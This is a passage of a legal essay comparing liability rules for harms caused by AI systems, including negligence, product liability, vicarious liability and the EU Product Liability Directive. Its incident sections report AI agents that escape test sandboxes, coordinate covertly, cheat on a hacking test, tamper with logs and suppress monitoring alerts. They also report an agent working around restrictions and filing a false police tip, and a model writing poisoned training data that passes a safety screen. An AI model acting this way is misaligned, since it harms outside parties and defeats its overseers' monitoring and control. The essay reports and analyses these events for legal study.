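Opacity is also less of an obstacle when the missing precaution was a test. A developer that has kept the weights can still run the skipped test on the same version of the model after the harm. If the agent uses forbidden passwords in one run out of 50 in that test, testing before release would probably have exposed the problem. The developer could then argue that it would have released the model anyway, but this comes close to admitting another kind of carelessness. Weil's objection remains strong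 where the victim claims that better training would have removed the behaviour, because an expert would have to show that such training existed and worked.

Some causation problems have nothing to do with carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that when a criminal steals someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Strict liability would not solve that problem either.

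### What counts as careful

If developers must prove that they were careful, they need to know what a court will accept. Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) suggest a professional standard like the one for doctors. Courts usually judge doctors by the accepted practice of their profession, so this could give developers a clearer target and spare jurors from inventing one. But accepted practice in medicine reflects the experience of many thousands of practitioners, while practice in frontier AI is set by a handful of competing companies, which could all be too lax.

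Ordinary negligence law gives custom less weight. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), voluntary AI safety standards already have legal force because American courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice. A developer that ignored an industry standard would therefore struggle to defend itself, while one that followed it could still lose if the standard was inadequate.

Courts must also decide whether a developer has to justify releasing an AI system at all. Weil expects them to ask only whether the developer used established safety techniques, just as they ask whether a driver was drunk or speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has not accepted the release of dangerous AI. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can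 be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That precedent allows courts to find a release negligent, but it concerned an extreme case. Most AI models are useful to many people and dangerous to a few, and a jury would find that balance much harder to judge.

### How close this comes to strict liability

How much the stronger inference differs from strict liability depends largely on what a developer must prove to rebut it. Many developers will be able to show that they ran the standard tests, but few will be able to prove that the remaining risk was worth taking, especially when the rate of harm was unknown. In ordinary negligence, not knowing the rate hurts the victim, who has to prove that the risk was large enough to require more care. The stronger inference shifts that burden to the developer, so a developer that must justify the remaining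 risk will usually be liable if it released a model without knowing how often it would misbehave.

Ramakrishnan accepts that his proposal would bring negligence closer to strict liability, and says developers would have a meaningful but small chance of escaping liability. He argues that even this chance gives a developer facing ruinous damages some reason to take extra care. He does not insist on the stronger form of the proposal, and thinks the weaker one would solve much of the problem.

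A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, Senate Bill 358, shows the remaining difference. It starts with nearly the same test as Ramakrishnan's, which is whether the system's conduct would be a tort if a person did it. If so, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct, the developer is liable even if it proves it was careful. The bill also lets courts presume that the system had whatever state of mind they would infer from similar conduct by a person.

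Supporters of strict liability can fairly ask why the law should keep a defence that seldom succeeds and is expensive to litigate. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* offers one answer, arguing that the usual case for strict liability overlooks how much it would raise the cost of compensating victims through companies' liability insurance. But the stronger inference of fault would also raise that cost if developers nearly always lost. Its main advantage over strict liability is narrower. A developer that can show it tested the system well, repaired faults promptly and made a defensible decision to release it would not pay for an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented, and the architect would bear the loss.

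## The case for product liability and employer-style liability

Even under the stronger inference, a developer that proves it was careful pays nothing, whereas product liability and vicarious liability can make careful companies pay. Product liability applies to sellers of defective goods, and vicarious liability makes employers responsible for wrongs their workers commit on the job. Neither requires the company to have foreseen much about the particular accident. A drinks company can be liable for an exploding bottle, and a delivery firm for a driver's crash, without knowing beforehand which bottle or driver would cause harm.

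### Two tests for a defective design

Most product liability claims about a model's behaviour would allege a defective design, because every copy has the same weights and so the same fault. American courts use two tests for design defects.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. The jury considers what the product did, so the test can cover behaviour that nobody designed or predicted. For example, if a bookkeeping tool destroys a stranger's drawings and the jury agrees that no ordinary customer would expect this, the developer can't defend itself by showing that it tested the tool carefully for months.

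The risk-utility test compares a design's risks with its benefits. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the benefits outweigh the risks, taking into account the likelihood and severity of the harm and the cost of a safer design.

Suppose customers give the office agent 20 million tasks a day, and a check that would stop it from deleting outsiders' files costs one cent a task, or $200,000 a day. If the agent destroys $400,000 worth of work once in 10 million tasks, the check would prevent $800,000 of losses a day, and leaving it out looks like a defect. If the rate is once in 100 million, the check would prevent only $80,000 a day. If nobody knows the rate, a California developer will struggle to prove its side, but in states where the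 plaintiff must prove that a reasonable safer design existed, the architect will struggle instead. The Restatement (Third) also counts only foreseeable risks, so developers aren't liable under its version of the test for harm that was unpredictable in kind. For such reasons, Ramakrishnan considers the risk-utility test close to negligence.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that "design" is the right word for most of what a model does, because training produces weights that developers have "discovered rather than designed". A developer does write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, and a plaintiff can attack a prompt that puts too much weight on pleasing users. But if the model has a hidden tendency that nobody wrote, jurors may not know what an alternative design would be. The plaintiff's real complaint is usually that the company tested too little. Catherine Sharkey, a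 law professor and the best-known advocate of product liability for AI, points out that developers choose the training data, the settings and the tests, and that plaintiffs can cite those choices. Ramakrishnan agrees, but expects jury instructions about design to distort how jurors weigh those choices.

The consumer-expectations test avoids that difficulty but works poorly for bystanders. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the company whose fertiliser had gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer". The architect's claim might survive this reasoning, since the bookkeeping firm also expected the agent to leave other people's files alone. But if a criminal used an AI hacking tool to empty someone's bank account, the victim's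 claim might fail because the tool did just what its user expected.

Warnings complicate the test further. The Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, thinks this definition suits physical goods much better than AI and would return to consumer expectations. But consumers who receive an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of risk, so under Geistfeld's approach an AI system can cause harm without having malfunctioned. That would reward a developer for disclosing that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong files. It seems fair to the bookkeeping firm, which can read the warning and restrict the agent, but less fair to the architect, who never receives it.

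### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

American law has not settled whether AI models are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with role-playing chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech.

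In May 2025 the court allowed most of the claims to proceed. It held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages, the chatbots' human mannerisms and the inability to exclude indecent content. The court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. It also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google helped build it into the app.

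The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it did not find that the app was defective. No trial followed. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

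*Garcia* is weaker authority on unpredictable behaviour than on chatbots in general, because it concerned deliberate choices not to check ages and to make the chatbots seem human. When a model produces a harmful sentence that nobody anticipated, the developer will argue that the complaint is about expression. Agents may be easier to bring within the ruling, since a command that deletes a file doesn't communicate an idea to anyone. The architect could also point to a design feature, such as the agent's power to delete files without approval.

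Congress could settle the question nationwide. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the bill would also make deployers liable if they substantially alter or misuse a system.

Sharkey no longer argues for applying product liability to all AI. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she wrote that few approaches held as much promise. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that a single rule for all AI, whether it treats AI as a product, a service or something immune from suit, will usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use and the type of harm. Like Ramakrishnan, they consider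 opacity a smaller problem than many scholars do. Their approach suits general-purpose models fairly well, since the same model may advise a patient and run an office's accounts. But it also makes liability harder to predict for the model's developer, who would have to prepare for several rules at once.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, goes further than *Garcia* and expressly defines software as a product. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into service from 9 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

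A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The phrase "a person" covers bystanders more naturally than a test based on consumers would. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. A developer that hosts its own model therefore cannot escape liability for a defect merely because the model acquired it after release.

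Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds it.
- The court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use, which resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference.
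- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive would not help the architect, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data that they use for professional purposes. If the agent had erased a family's photographs instead, the family could claim. A person tricked out of their savings by an agent could not claim, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to fraud alone.

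The directive also gives manufacturers a defence to liability if they prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is objective, a developer that never tested its agent cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence does not help when only the particular instance of harm was unpredictable. If the rate of harm was unknown, a developer could argue that nobody could have known the tendency was common enough to be a defect, but this would be difficult if ordinary testing would have revealed the tendency itself.

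The defence is strongest for harm that was unpredictable in kind, such as uploads that crack storage drives by making them vibrate. Even then, a developer may lose the defence over time, because the directive also covers knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer controls the product. The nursery paint's manufacturer gave up control when it sold the tin, but a manufacturer that can supply updates still has it. Once engineers had published the discovery about the drives, a developer that kept offering the same agent would find it hard to argue that the risk was unknown.

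Member states may exclude or limit this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. In June, Inside Privacy listed nine countries that had chosen to retain it, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Several governments had not yet published drafts. A developer could therefore owe compensation for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Sweden.

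The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims outside product law. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims, including any that the architect might bring.

### Models that nobody sold

American product liability covers only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially, so it would not help people harmed by a model that a developer was still testing, as OpenAI was in July 2026, or using only internally.

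The boundary can be arbitrary even when a company does sell a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses a second, internal model to detect misuse of its public models. The monitor misses signs that a customer is attacking critical infrastructure. The victims may have a product claim if the monitor is a component of the public product, but probably not if it runs separately and never communicates with the public models, although the developer's mistake is the same in both cases.

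Courts could extend product liability to models that nobody sells, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so if a developer's non-commercial release of a model counted as distribution, a hobbyist who put the model into a free app might be liable too.

The European directive partly closes this gap. It covers manufacturers that develop products for their own use and applies when a business first uses such a product in the Union. An agent a developer runs only in its Dublin office might therefore qualify, while one it runs only in San Francisco would not.

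### The model as an employee

Vicarious liability does not depend on a sale. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the employer must pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver without fault. The usual justification is that the employer chose the work, profits from it and can insure against accidents. Anat Lior and other scholars whom Ramakrishnan discusses would similarly make the users and developers of AI systems liable for acts that would be torts if a person committed them.

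Employers can be liable for very surprising acts by their employees. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock, and turned some wheels on the dock's wall for no clear reason. Water flooded the dock's tanks, and the ship slid off its blocks. A federal appeals court held the government liable, even though nobody could have predicted what the sailor did, because sailors coming and going were a normal part of having the ship there and it was foreseeable that they might do some damage.

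An employer is liable only for acts within the scope of employment, so the rule is most useful when an agent pursues its assigned goal by unexpected means. The office agent deleted the drawings to make room for the invoices, so it was doing its job, though badly. Ramakrishnan gives the contrasting example of an agent that someone sends online to buy party supplies and that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Courts would have to stretch the doctrine to cover that fraud. They would also have to stretch it to cover a model that someone unconnected to the developer has downloaded, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

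### Can a model commit a tort?

An employer is liable for a worker's actions only if the worker committed a tort, so a court applying this rule to an AI system would have to find that the system committed one. Alexander, Simon and Pinard found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on their status, and an object has no legal duties to breach.

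The simplest approach is to judge an AI system's conduct as though a person had done it, as Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 proposes. This works well for fraud or theft, and can compensate victims for purely financial losses that negligence law does not cover. It is harder to apply to carelessness because, as Ramakrishnan notes, a model may produce a mistaken diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call careless.

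Mihailis Diamantis and others suggest comparing error rates instead. A diagnostic model would count as negligent if it made mistakes more often than competent doctors. Ramakrishnan objects that the comparison becomes circular once nearly all doctors use the same model. General-purpose models may also have no human equivalent. For example, if an AI assistant that runs every appliance in a house accidentally burns the house down, it is unclear whose error rate should be the benchmark.

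Judging an agent by its error rate also differs from how courts judge people, which is by their conduct on a particular occasion. A driver with an excellent record is still negligent when she runs a red light. Suppose human bookkeepers wrongly destroy outsiders' files once in five million tasks, and the office agent does so once in ten million. If courts compared only these rates, the agent would never be negligent, however reckless a particular deletion was.

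Judging each act separately avoids this result and suits the office agent. A person who found a stranger's drawings behind an old password and deleted them without checking whose they were would be careless, so the company would be liable if its agent did the same. But if the agent's uploads cracked the storage drives, the company would owe nothing, because a person who uploaded the same files would be blameless. On this approach, vicarious liability makes companies pay for unexpected acts that people would recognise as wrong, but largely excuses them for unpredictable kinds of harm.

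Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that a model can behave reasonably while its developer does not. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because the developer connected it to an unreliable database. If the model had no reason to distrust the database, it committed no "tort", yet the developer should be liable if it chose the source carelessly. Supporters of vicarious liability can reply that the victim could still sue the developer for negligence. That reply is weaker against his worry that vicarious liability would distort developers' incentives. A developer might prevent misuse equally well by training its model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking customers' identities before giving them a more compliant version. Vicarious liability would favour the refusals, because they make the model's conduct look more careful, even if the identity checks would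 stop more attacks.

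## How precisely a harm must be foreseen: the evidence from recent incidents

Vicarious liability can cover conduct that nobody expected, but under most of the other rules a company may escape liability if the kind of harm was unpredictable, and not just the particular instance. Lawyers used to debate this difference mainly with hypothetical cases, but in 2026 AI agents caused several incidents that help show how often each type of unpredictability arises.

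### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it off the open internet, but agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

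Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents using an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although their sandboxes were separate. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

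About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack took roughly two and a half days and 17,600 separate actions, according to the summary of California's later lawsuit in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI first reported that the agents were after the test's solutions, but the METR investigation found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

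That motive makes the attack easier to understand. Developers already knew that training can reward shortcuts, and these agents used a very elaborate shortcut that went through another company's computers.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. On 21 July, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident".

The incident surprised some specialists too. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls it "absolutely wild". This is good evidence that few people foresaw the event in detail. But agents had escaped from sandboxes before, so the event was of a familiar kind even if its scale and organisation were unprecedented. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that Anthropic had reported agents escaping to cheat on tasks, and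 that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### California's case that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the community at large. The state is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from those practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

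The state is not suing for negligence or asking for compensation for Hugging Face, so the court may never decide what OpenAI would owe in an ordinary tort claim. What OpenAI knew will probably still matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld public-nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it puts on its public models, and that it failed to follow its own policies. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

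The state also writes that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with calling the attack foreseeable if the state means that OpenAI could foresee the kind of harm but not the particular instance. Similarly, the keeper of a savage dog can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing when or whom.

The strength of the evidence for foreseeability depends mainly on its date. The alleged signs in the weeks before the attack would be the strongest evidence if the state can prove them, because they would show that OpenAI had reason to know its sandboxes were leaking. OpenAI had also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but such general warnings are weak evidence of whether a particular test was safe.

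The other incidents in the complaint are less useful on this point, because OpenAI and others identified them only after the Hugging Face attack. They include:

- break-ins at databases of code that many applications rely on;
- attacks on public information websites;
- access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information;
- an attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents gained administrator-level access.

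These discoveries suggest that the danger was widespread, but they show what OpenAI should have foreseen in early July only if it could have made them by then. The same is true of a report that OpenAI published in October. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers cite it as disclosing that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's report would count heavily against the company after an accident in December, but much less after one in July.

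California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How often this happened depends on the number of test runs. If there were 80 escapes in 8,000 runs, the rate would be one in 100, and a careful developer would surely have stopped. With 8 million runs, it would be one in 100,000, and the decision whether to continue would depend much more on how much damage each escape could do. OpenAI can presumably calculate the rate, but the state complains that the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

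OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge identified by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Saying that every major lab had identified the challenge would be risky in a negligence case, though it may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant. If every major developer had identified the problem before July, a reasonable developer would have expected it. OpenAI would do better to argue that the industry learned only from this attack how serious the problem was.

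OpenAI could also argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts that instruct the models how to behave. A jury could still decide that the whole industry was careless.

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The claims about ignored warnings, broken policies and a culture that put growth before safety are allegations that no court has ruled on. The figure of more than 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it.

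### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic has had similar problems on a smaller scale. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

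In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. In October, *Fortune* reported that the police had called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

Nobody could sue successfully over this tip unless it caused a loss. Suppose detectives had believed it and held an innocent man for two days. Anthropic could say that it had never imagined a model giving false evidence about a murder. The man could answer that anyone can foresee that an agent with live internet access may put false information into a real form, and that some forms go to the police. On his description, the particular harm was unpredictable, and its rate probably was too, since nobody had counted how often such things happened.

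After finding these incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This precaution works even if nobody has foreseen the particular accident.

### Right once and wrong the next time

Google researchers have measured unpredictability in individual cases more directly. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 percent.

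Taking 97 percent as the single-try score, about 11 in every 100 questions were ones that the best models could answer, but not reliably. A customer who tried such a question once and got the right answer would have learned little about the next attempt. If the models had failed only on a fixed set of questions, repetition would hardly have lowered their scores, and a developer could have warned customers about those questions.

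This is weak support for an excuse, because although the developer cannot say which answer will be wrong, it now knows that some will be and has an estimate of how many. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the errors, so a developer selling a tool that reads medicine labels from photographs would have a specific reason to add a second check. The estimate does not carry over directly to that tool, because the test used questions chosen because they had caused trouble. But a company can run the same kind of test on its own product, and after that it can no longer say that the error rate was unknown.

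### When a surprise becomes common knowledge

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, is a better example of something people had not foreseen. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model sometimes argued that AI should enslave humanity or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples showed users asking for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

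Before publishing, the researchers asked other AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various possible results, with the real ones mixed in. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. Few studies have recorded so clearly what experts expected before they knew the answer, and their answers avoid the hindsight that troubled the judges in *The Wagon Mound*.

Suppose that in January 2025, a month before the paper appeared, a software company retrained a model on its archive of old and badly flawed code and used the model to answer customers' questions. When a customer mentioned that he could not sleep, the model recommended a dangerous dose of sleeping pills, which put him in hospital. The company could truthfully say that hardly anyone in the field would have connected bad code with bad medical advice. If the same thing happened in 2026, that argument would fail,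 because a careful company would have known about the research and tested the retrained model on subjects other than programming.

But even the company in 2025 might not have a complete excuse. People already knew that chatbots could give dangerous advice. The researchers discovered a new route to that harm, and an unexpected route was no defence in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. A claim based only on the retraining would be weak, since nobody then had reason to think that it made advice more dangerous. The customer would have a stronger claim that the company should not have let any chatbot answer medical questions without safeguards.

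Publication therefore changes what counts as careful more clearly than it changes which harms are foreseeable. Publication can also happen quickly. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's complaint raises the possibility of rogue agents interfering with power grids and hospital systems. A developer whose agents disabled a grid next year could hardly claim that nobody had thought of that risk.

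Knowing about a danger does not always make it preventable. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play. A company might know about emergent misalignment, screen its data carefully and still release a misaligned model. Negligence law would probably excuse that company, and Weil wants strict liability to cover such cases.

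### Choosing the description

The result in most of these cases depends on how a court describes the harm. Before the July attack, someone at OpenAI might have written down any of these risks:

- An AI system may do something harmful that nobody expects.
- An agent in a hacking test may get out and break into an outsider's computers.
- Hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes may organise themselves and attack Hugging Face to find out how a test is scored.

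The harm was plainly foreseeable as the first statement describes it, but probably not as the third does. A victim would want the court to use the first description, and the developer would want the third. Nearly every harm would be foreseeable if courts used descriptions as broad as the first, and hardly any would be if they used descriptions as narrow as the third.

The scope-of-liability element of negligence offers a partial answer. The court can start with the alleged carelessness and ask what about it would have worried a sensible person. Here, OpenAI allegedly tested skilled hacking models in a poorly contained and poorly monitored environment. The obvious worry is the one described in the second statement, and the attack on Hugging Face clearly fits that description.

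This approach also explains why the first statement is too broad. If an engineer warned a manager only that the model might do something harmful, the manager could take general measures, such as monitoring or delaying the test, but would not know what else to change. A warning that agents might break out and attack other companies would let the manager improve the isolation, watch the network traffic and have someone available at night to stop the test if necessary.

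Some of the detail in the third statement does matter, though. A monitor that examines each agent separately may miss 1,200 agents sharing discoveries on a message board. If OpenAI had guarded well against a single escaping agent but had no reason to expect cooperation between sandboxes, its argument that it took reasonable care would be much stronger. Coordination might also explain the extent of the damage, but that would help OpenAI less, since courts usually make a careless defendant pay for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of harm.

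A court still has some freedom, because the victim chooses which carelessness to allege. In the Philadelphia example, the detained man would complain about live internet access rather than a failure to teach the model the rules on police evidence. Good lawyers will choose the missing precaution that makes the harm look most natural. The defendant can reply only that the precaution was unreasonable or would not have worked, which disputes breach or causation rather than foreseeability.

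### What each rule would decide

The table applies the main positions to three incidents: the Hugging Face attack, the Philadelphia tip (supposing it had led to the man's detention), and the dangerous advice about sleeping pills. It omits limits on the type of loss. The animal and ultrahazardous rules normally require physical harm, so they might not cover the first two incidents. The negligence entries use the stronger form of the malfunction inference.

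| Rule | Hugging Face attack | False police tip | Pill advice, January 2025 | Pill advice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse for unforeseeable harm | No excuse, unless the court uses the narrow description | Probably no excuse | Strongest case for an excuse | No excuse |
| Dangerous-animal rule | OpenAI pays if it knew that its agents tended to break out | Anthropic pays if it knew of similar conduct | Company does not pay | Depends on whether research on other models counts as knowledge |
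| Ultrahazardous activity | OpenAI may pay, if careful testing would still be highly dangerous | Anthropic does not pay | Company does not pay | Company does not pay |
| Negligence with inference | OpenAI pays unless it proves it was careful | Anthropic pays unless it proves it was careful | Company has a good chance of proving it was careful | Company probably pays if it never tested the model |
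| Product liability | Doubtful, because OpenAI was using the agents itself | Doubtful for the same reason | Company may pay under the consumer-expectations test | Company probably pays |
| Vicarious liability | OpenAI probably pays, because the agents were pursuing their task | Anthropic pays if the tip was part of the task | Company pays if a person giving that advice would be at fault | Same as in 2025 |

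The positions on the Hugging Face incident are closer than the public argument might suggest. Even someone who would excuse unforeseeable harm could hold OpenAI liable under the second description if the state's allegations about weak safeguards are true.

The positions differ more sharply on the pill advice of January 2025, the only one of these incidents that could plausibly be called unpredictable in kind. But such harms may be more common than this small collection suggests. Investigators found the message board because Hugging Face had noticed a break-in, which companies already look for. If a model were causing a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, there might be no system to detect it and no category in which to record it, much as the family in the nursery had no reason to suspect the paint.

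## How each rule affects safety spending, scale of use and testing

Companies can spend money looking for harms that nobody has recorded yet, and how much they are willing to spend depends partly on what they would owe if something went wrong. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School set out the standard economic analysis of this effect. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compared the two rules, and *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) restated the comparison and defended a much wider use of strict liability. His method is to subtract the cost of precautions, and the harm that happens despite them, from an activity's total benefits. The better rule is the one that leaves the larger total. Who bears a loss does not affect that total, although it matters greatly to victims such as the architect whose drawings the office agent deleted.

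### Care and scale in one example

Suppose the office agent's developer can sell it to bookkeeping firms, law firms and housing charities. Each of these groups is one block of use, and the developer has to test the agent separately for each because they use it differently. Without testing, the agent's expected harm to outsiders is $10 million per block. Spending $3 million on testing for a block would reduce its expected harm to $4 million, and spending $8 million would reduce it to $2 million.

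The table gives the cost per block in millions of dollars. The last column applies if a court would consider $3 million of testing careful enough.

| Testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Spending $3 million is best for society, because the more expensive testing would cost $5 million more and prevent only $2 million more harm. It is also the developer's cheapest choice under both rules. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both testing and harm, so it chooses the spending that minimises their total. Under negligence, it spends $3 million to avoid paying for $10 million of harm.

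Under strict liability the developer pays for the $4 million of harm per block that remains after careful testing, whereas under negligence the victims bear it. This affects how many blocks the developer sells. Suppose that, after running costs, the bookkeeping firms would bring in $12 million, the law firms $8 million and the charities $5 million. Under strict liability each block costs the developer $7 million, so it sells to the bookkeeping and law firms but not to the charities. Under negligence each block costs it only $3 million, so it sells to all three. The charities' block brings in $5 million but costs society $7 million, a net loss of $2 million. In this example, strict liability produces the efficient amount of use and negligence produces too much.

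Negligence also works less well if courts don't know which precautions were available. Shavell's examples include how often a driver checks the mirrors, whether a construction firm should have replaced an old crane, and whether a blasting company could have used a new test to predict danger. If the court has never heard of the office agent's $3 million test, a developer that skips it will look careful, and the harm in each block will be $10 million. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only what the agent did and how much damage it caused. This advantage of strict liability should be larger for frontier AI than for cranes, because the tests are new and developers know the most about them.

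An excessive standard of care does less damage here. If the court required $8 million of testing, the developer would do better to spend $3 million, accept that a court would call it careless, and pay for the remaining $4 million of harm, for a total of $7 million, as under strict liability. The stronger malfunction inference can have a similar effect, because some careful developers will fail to prove that they were careful. If they succeed in only one case in four, they will expect to pay $3 million of the remaining $4 million. With the $3 million of testing, each block will then cost them $6 million, so they will turn the charities down.

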